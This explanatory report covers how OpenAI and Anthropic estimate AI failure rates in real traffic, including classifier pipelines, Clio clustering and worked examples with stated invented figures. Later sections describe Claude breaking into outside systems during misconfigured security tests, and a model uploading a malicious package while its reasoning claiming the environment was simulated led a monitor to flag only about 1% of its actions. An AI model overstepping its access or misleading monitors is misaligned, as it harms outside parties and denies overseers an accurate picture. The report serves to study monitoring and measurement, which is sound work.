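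OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) used the same method for the next model and acknowledged "sometimes significant biases" in the estimates. It estimated that about 0.056% of replies contained harassment. It also reported an apparent increase in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspects that some of the flagged cases were false positives caused by removing personal details from the conversations.

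Production evaluations resemble Clio less than OpenAI's other methods do. Both use a model to label real conversations, but Clio only analyzes existing conversations, while production evaluations replay them to generate replies that no user received. OpenAI also starts with a fixed list of failures and publishes their rates, including very low ones. A rate of one in 19,000 doesn't identify anyone, so OpenAI can publish it without the minimum group size that might hide a cluster of 36 conversations.

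### Test scores beside production rates

Williams and colleagues also reported the same models' results on the difficult prompts mentioned in the first section, so adversarial failure rates can be compared directly with prevalence. The figures below are for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures in real traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | about 1,200 |
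| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.004% | about 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% | none |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% | none |

The ratio between failure rates in adversarial tests and in ChatGPT traffic varies by type of failure. The model failed about three times as often on difficult prompts about violence as on those about hate, yet in real traffic, failures involving violence were about a third as common as those involving hate. In the last two rows, the difficult prompts produced no failures, although both types occurred in real use.

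The researchers tried to predict production rates from test results by fitting a separate line for each category to the results for three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, this predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4. Three models are very few for fitting a line, so data from more models might improve the predictions.

Failure rates in tests and in real traffic can also move in opposite directions. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reports tests in which a model plays a difficult user over a long conversation. In those tests, replies that encouraged emotional reliance fell from 4.7% with GPT-5.2 to 1.5% with GPT-5.4. In real traffic, they rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 conversations. The rise is too large to be sampling error, since the rates are based on roughly 25 cases in 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and 225 in 700,000 with GPT-5.4.

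The new model may not be the cause. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models. OpenAI also updates the instructions that ChatGPT runs with, and ChatGPT's users may have changed too. But anyone who saw only the test scores would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

### Unlisted failures and other companies

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's closest equivalent to Clio's open-ended clustering, a system for finding failures that are not on any list. Reasoning models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, judge whether ChatGPT did anything to cause it, then cluster and summarise the problems they find. In one case, ChatGPT kept promising to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours.

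Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Focusing on these conversations makes the search more efficient, but the system would miss harmful replies that users are happy with, as they often were in the disempowerment study. Sheahan does not report how common any of the failures were or mention an aggregation threshold like Clio's.

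Google and Microsoft do not appear to have published comparable failure rates for their chatbots. Outsiders can roughly estimate such rates by replaying public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI's models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. Most estimates were within a factor of about ten of the real rates, and on average they were off by a factor of about three. The errors were far larger for failures involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

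Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's adversarial testing tool, and the two methods ranked them in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This may be because both methods mostly detect common failures. A failure as rare as GPT-5.4's reinforcement of delusions would be expected about 0.5 times in 10,000 replies, so it could hardly affect the ranking. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They also could not check the other companies' results against real traffic, because those companies' production data are private.

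OpenAI has since used replays to study its staff's work with Codex, its coding agent. In September 2026, it reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, its new model GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, Sol. Like the 65% from October 2025, this figure is relative and does not show how often either model misbehaved.

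## Counting a failure that red-teaming has already found

Most of the failure rates in the last two sections came from defining a failure in advance and having a model check real conversations for it. This method suits red-team findings well, because the testers already know what the failure looks like. Anthropic, however, designed Clio mainly to find problems that nobody has thought to test for. Tamkin and colleagues call these "unknown unknowns" and point out that red-teamers can test only for issues they think to look for.

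### Turning the finding into a question

Testers usually describe a failure by the method that produced it. In the delusion example, a forty-message script gets the model to agree that the neighbours are sending signals through the television. To count the failure in real use, an analyst has to ask about the model's response, for example "Did the assistant endorse a delusional belief?", which covers the failure whatever the user said beforehand. Asking whether the user followed such a script would count only people who happened to talk like the testers.

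The count for a jailbreak can vary greatly depending on how the analyst defines the failure. An analyst could count how often users try the jailbreak that testers found, how often it works, or how often the model gives the forbidden answer for any reason. The last count includes users who used a different jailbreak and users who simply asked.

The question also needs a definition that settles borderline cases. When Anthropic measured sycophancy in requests for personal guidance, it used a classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. A definition for delusions would have to settle whether comforting someone counts, whether fiction counts, and whether one lapse in a long conversation is enough.

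The analyst then runs a screener to remove clearly irrelevant conversations and uses a classifier to answer the question for each one that remains. The number of conversations the classifier flags is the count. Clio clusters only those flagged conversations, to show what kinds there are.

Patterns among the flagged conversations can help developers fix the failure as well as describe it. In Anthropic's guidance study, people pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Some criticised Claude's first assessment, and others supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Anthropic used these patterns to write training scenarios for its next models.

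The red team's transcripts contain known failures, so running them through the screener and classifier gives an estimate of sensitivity without anyone reading a user's messages. The estimate will probably be too high, because a script tuned to make a model fail tends to produce blatant failures, which are easy to recognise. The transcripts are little help in estimating false positives, which come from ordinary conversations.

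### Forty failures in a million conversations

Suppose a sample of one million conversations contains 40 in which the assistant endorsed a delusion, each from a different account. A screener keeps 90% of these, along with 20,000 harmless conversations. A classifier then catches 90% of the failures that reach it and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless conversations. (All of these figures are invented.)

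| Stage | Real failures | Harmless conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 40 | 999,960 | 1,000,000 |
| Kept by the screener | 36 | 20,000 | 20,036 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 32.4 | 100 | 132.4 |

The system reports about 132 cases, 3.3 times the true number. About 100 of them are false, and about eight real failures are missing.

The calculation assumes that the classifier catches 90% of the failures the screener kept. If both models tend to miss the same subtle cases, the classifier would catch more than 90% of the failures that remain after screening, but this could add at most four cases to the total. The false positive rate, assumed to be 0.5%, matters much more. At 0.1%, the system would report about 52 cases, and at 1%, about 232. This rate has to be measured on conversations that passed the screener.

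If someone is allowed to read the 132 flagged conversations, the count is easy to correct. They would find about 32 real failures (32.4 on average). The two steps together catch 81% of failures, so dividing 32.4 by 0.81 gives the true total of 40. This correction requires a good estimate of sensitivity but not the false positive rate.

Clustering the 132 conversations would also help the analyst improve the question. Suppose 60 are from people writing fiction about paranoid characters, 40 are from people worried about a relative's delusions, and 32 are real failures. If Clio hid clusters with fewer than 50 accounts (an invented threshold), it would show only the fiction cluster, where every conversation is a false alarm. The analyst would then know that the question needs to exclude fiction more clearly.

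Suppose the analyst gives Clio the same million conversations and asks only what each user wanted. The analyst would find no sign of delusions, because the threshold would hide the 40 failures if k-means put them in one cluster, and larger clusters would absorb them if it did not.

The reported figure of 132 is badly wrong, but the analyst can see from it that there is something to check and can then correct it, whereas the open-ended run leaves nothing to correct.

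### When open-ended discovery is the better choice

A classifier can only find failures that someone has thought to look for. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. The company had red-teamed the model but did not expect to have anticipated every problem. Staff therefore had Claude pick out conversations in which it had operated a computer, and ran Clio on those. Tamkin and colleagues report that the safety team used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts.

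Clio also found many accounts using the same complex prompt structure to get Claude to take part in sexually explicit roleplay. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it can find such coordination even when the wording varies and a search for exact phrases might miss it.

Once a failure has been found, a classifier can count how often it occurs. In OpenAI's replay method, an automated audit looks for new kinds of failure, and Williams and colleagues then write a fixed grading prompt for each kind they want to track. One such failure, in which the model used the browser as a calculator, first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later found that their audit would have caught it before release, and they added it to the failures they track with a fixed prompt.

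A red-team finding can skip the discovery step, although open-ended clustering may still turn up related failures that the testers missed.

### How Anthropic's safety runs differ

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it turns off the aggregation threshold and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff link the results to accounts. These safety runs can also include some traffic from Anthropic's own API, which its published research leaves out. They still exclude certain accounts, including trusted organisations whose agreements do not allow Anthropic to retain their data.

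Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic's safety team reviewed clusters of political conversations and investigated some of them further, often by running Clio again and sometimes by reading a limited number of conversations. The violations it found were mostly ordinary campaigning tasks, such as writing campaign material, and it removed the accounts involved. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic does not take automated action based only on a cluster, because some people in it may have done nothing wrong.

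In the example above, turning off the threshold would reveal the 40 failures only if k-means had put them in the same cluster. The larger advantage is that authorised staff can open individual conversations, so they could read the 132 that the classifier flagged and work out the true number.

It is less clear whether safety staff would be allowed to read conversations to check for this failure. Tamkin and colleagues describe safety staff reading conversations flagged for breaking Anthropic's Usage Policy. A user who confides a delusion has broken no rule, even if Claude responds badly. Anthropic's exception for auditing its safety systems might cover such a check, but Anthropic's examples are mostly about catching users who misbehave.

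Safety teams also have little reason to calculate rates, since their job is to find and stop particular people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and surveillance. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical misuse. They show what some attackers managed to do with Claude, but not how common such attacks are.

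### Why disagreement between two measures is not an error rate

Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's concern ratings, from 1 to 5, with flags from Anthropic's older safety classifiers on 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from 31 October to 13 November 2024. Across clusters, the correlation between average rating and flag rate was 0.71, so the average rating accounts for about half of the variation in flag rates.

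The researchers then looked at clusters where the measures disagreed. The classifiers had flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in one about unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged too many harmless conversations about choosing profile pictures and about security-related programming.

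The 69% of conversations in the roleplay cluster that the classifiers didn't flag may not all be violations, so 69% isn't necessarily the share of violations they missed. Suppose the cluster has 1,000 conversations, of which the classifiers flagged 310. The table gives three possibilities.

| Conversations that broke the rules | Correct flags | False flags | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 310 | 0 | 31% |
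| 400 | 200 | 110 | 50% |
| 310 | 310 | 0 | 100% |

All three fit a flag rate of 31%. A high concern rating makes the last one less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the rating and the classifiers measure different things. The rating prompt gives conversations about possible self-harm as an example of a 4. A user who talks about self-harm may need help urgently without having broken any rule, so a classifier for rule-breaking could be right not to flag the conversation.

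Averages can also hide disagreement. In a cluster of 100 conversations, the model could give high ratings to 50 and the classifiers could flag the other 50. The cluster's average rating and flag rate could then both look reasonable, even though the two measures disagreed about every conversation.

Under strong assumptions, an analyst can use two imperfect measures to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by catching, marking and recatching fish. Suppose high ratings pick out 300 conversations, the classifiers flag 200, and 120 are in both groups. The classifiers caught 40% of the conversations with high ratings. If they also caught 40% of all violations, there are 500 violations in total.

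This works only if neither measure produces false flags and each is equally likely to catch a case whether or not the other caught it. Neither assumption seems safe here. Both measures easily catch blatant violations, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. False flags from only one measure raise the estimate.

Tamkin and colleagues note that Claude may have refused requests that the classifiers missed, so even an exact measure of the classifiers' sensitivity would not give Claude's failure rate.

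### What the public data leave out

Outside researchers mostly have to work with what companies publish, which has the largest gaps for failures that involve getting past a model's safeguards. In the 2026 pilot with outside researchers, for example, Anthropic's staff withheld or edited clusters that described how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

The edited and removed clusters held 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85% in the Oxford study and 2.96% in the METR study. Anthropic gives only these totals. Staff also checked the clusters for privacy and quality, so the share that described ways around the safeguards may be smaller.

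Suppose someone uses data like Stanford's to estimate how often people get past Claude's safeguards, and finds 50 such conversations among 250,000, or 0.02%. Staff edited or removed clusters containing about 10,700 other conversations. The rate is 0.02% if none of those involved getting past a safeguard, but 4.3%, more than 200 times as high, if all of them did. The true rate is probably much closer to 0.02% than to 4.3%, but it can't be calculated from the published totals.

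The omissions lower the estimate, because staff removed or obscured the clusters most likely to contain what the researcher is counting. Removing a random 4% of conversations would have left the rate about the same. Editing a cluster's description can also lower the estimate, because its conversations stay in the total but the description no longer shows what happened in them. The delusion example would hardly be affected, since nobody in it is trying to get past a safeguard.

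Anthropic says it wants to inform the public about misuse of Claude without making misuse easier. It told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why, and it shares aggregated data on violations with its own safeguards team. Withholding the methods seems sensible, because a cluster description could serve as instructions. But a total alone would not reveal a method, so Anthropic could publish how often users got past its safeguards and keep the details private.

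The pilot also excluded business and API customers. API customers can build Claude into their own software and write their own instructions for it, so their failure rates may differ a lot from those on Claude.ai. If the API carried as many conversations as the consumer products and had ten times their rate of some failure, the overall rate would be 5.5 times the consumer rate. The consumer rate could also be higher than the overall rate, because Claude has few chances to endorse a delusion when a business uses it only to sort invoices.

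For Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. People who plan to misuse the product may be less willing to agree. OpenAI's replay study has similar gaps and also left out API traffic.

The disempowerment study doesn't measure how often jailbreaks work on Claude, because its screener removed jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's published rates come closer, since they count harmful replies of each type whether or not the user tried a jailbreak. They can show how often ChatGPT produced graphic violence, for example, but not how often a particular jailbreak worked.

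### When a count finds nothing

Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons why Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Errors can occur at any step, and people trying to avoid notice can disguise what they are doing or spread it over several requests to different models. Clio also finds only patterns across many conversations, so it is not suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse.

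If a classifier finds no failures, that result can put an upper limit on how often they occur. If it found none in a random sample of a million conversations and never missed one, the true rate would be below about three per million, with 95% confidence. If it caught only 81% of failures, the limit would be about 3.7 per million. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would allow up to about 370 failures a day.

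Before checking GPT-5.4's real traffic, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of it. Their audit then found none. Giving a specific rate is more useful than stating generally that nothing turned up, because readers can tell how common a missed problem would have to be to contradict the prediction. The result still depends on how well the audit detects new problems, and the only evidence for that comes from one fairly common problem, the browser trick.

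Very rare failures may not appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million would have only about a 10% chance of containing one. They suggest oversampling conversations where the failure is more likely and then correcting for this, much as Pinterest does with posts that break its rules.

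### Searching 481 million transcripts

When even one case of a failure would be serious, a company may care more about finding it than about measuring a rate. Anthropic ran such a search in 2026, after discovering that Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The test environments were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

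The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Anthropic (2026) explains that the AI agent it relied on for the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, and identified a fourth incident in it.

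Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many tests unrelated to security, training environments, and logs from AI agents working under other agents. The list, which ends with "and more", describes records of internal testing and training and does not mention customers' conversations.

The search had two steps, like the procedure for counting a known failure. The first step flagged transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. This produced 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of those searched. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

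Finding all four incidents again is a useful check, but four is a small sample. A search that caught each incident only 47% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so a different kind of incident might be harder to catch.

A model that reviews transcripts can be misled by the reasoning in them. In a separate test, Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The large search found this incident despite the same reasoning.

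Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would not measure how often such incidents happen in ordinary use. All four happened in security tests where Anthropic had told Claude to attack a target and had turned off the safeguards that protect its released models. The other transcripts came from a wide variety of tests and training tasks, so the total doesn't represent any group of users.
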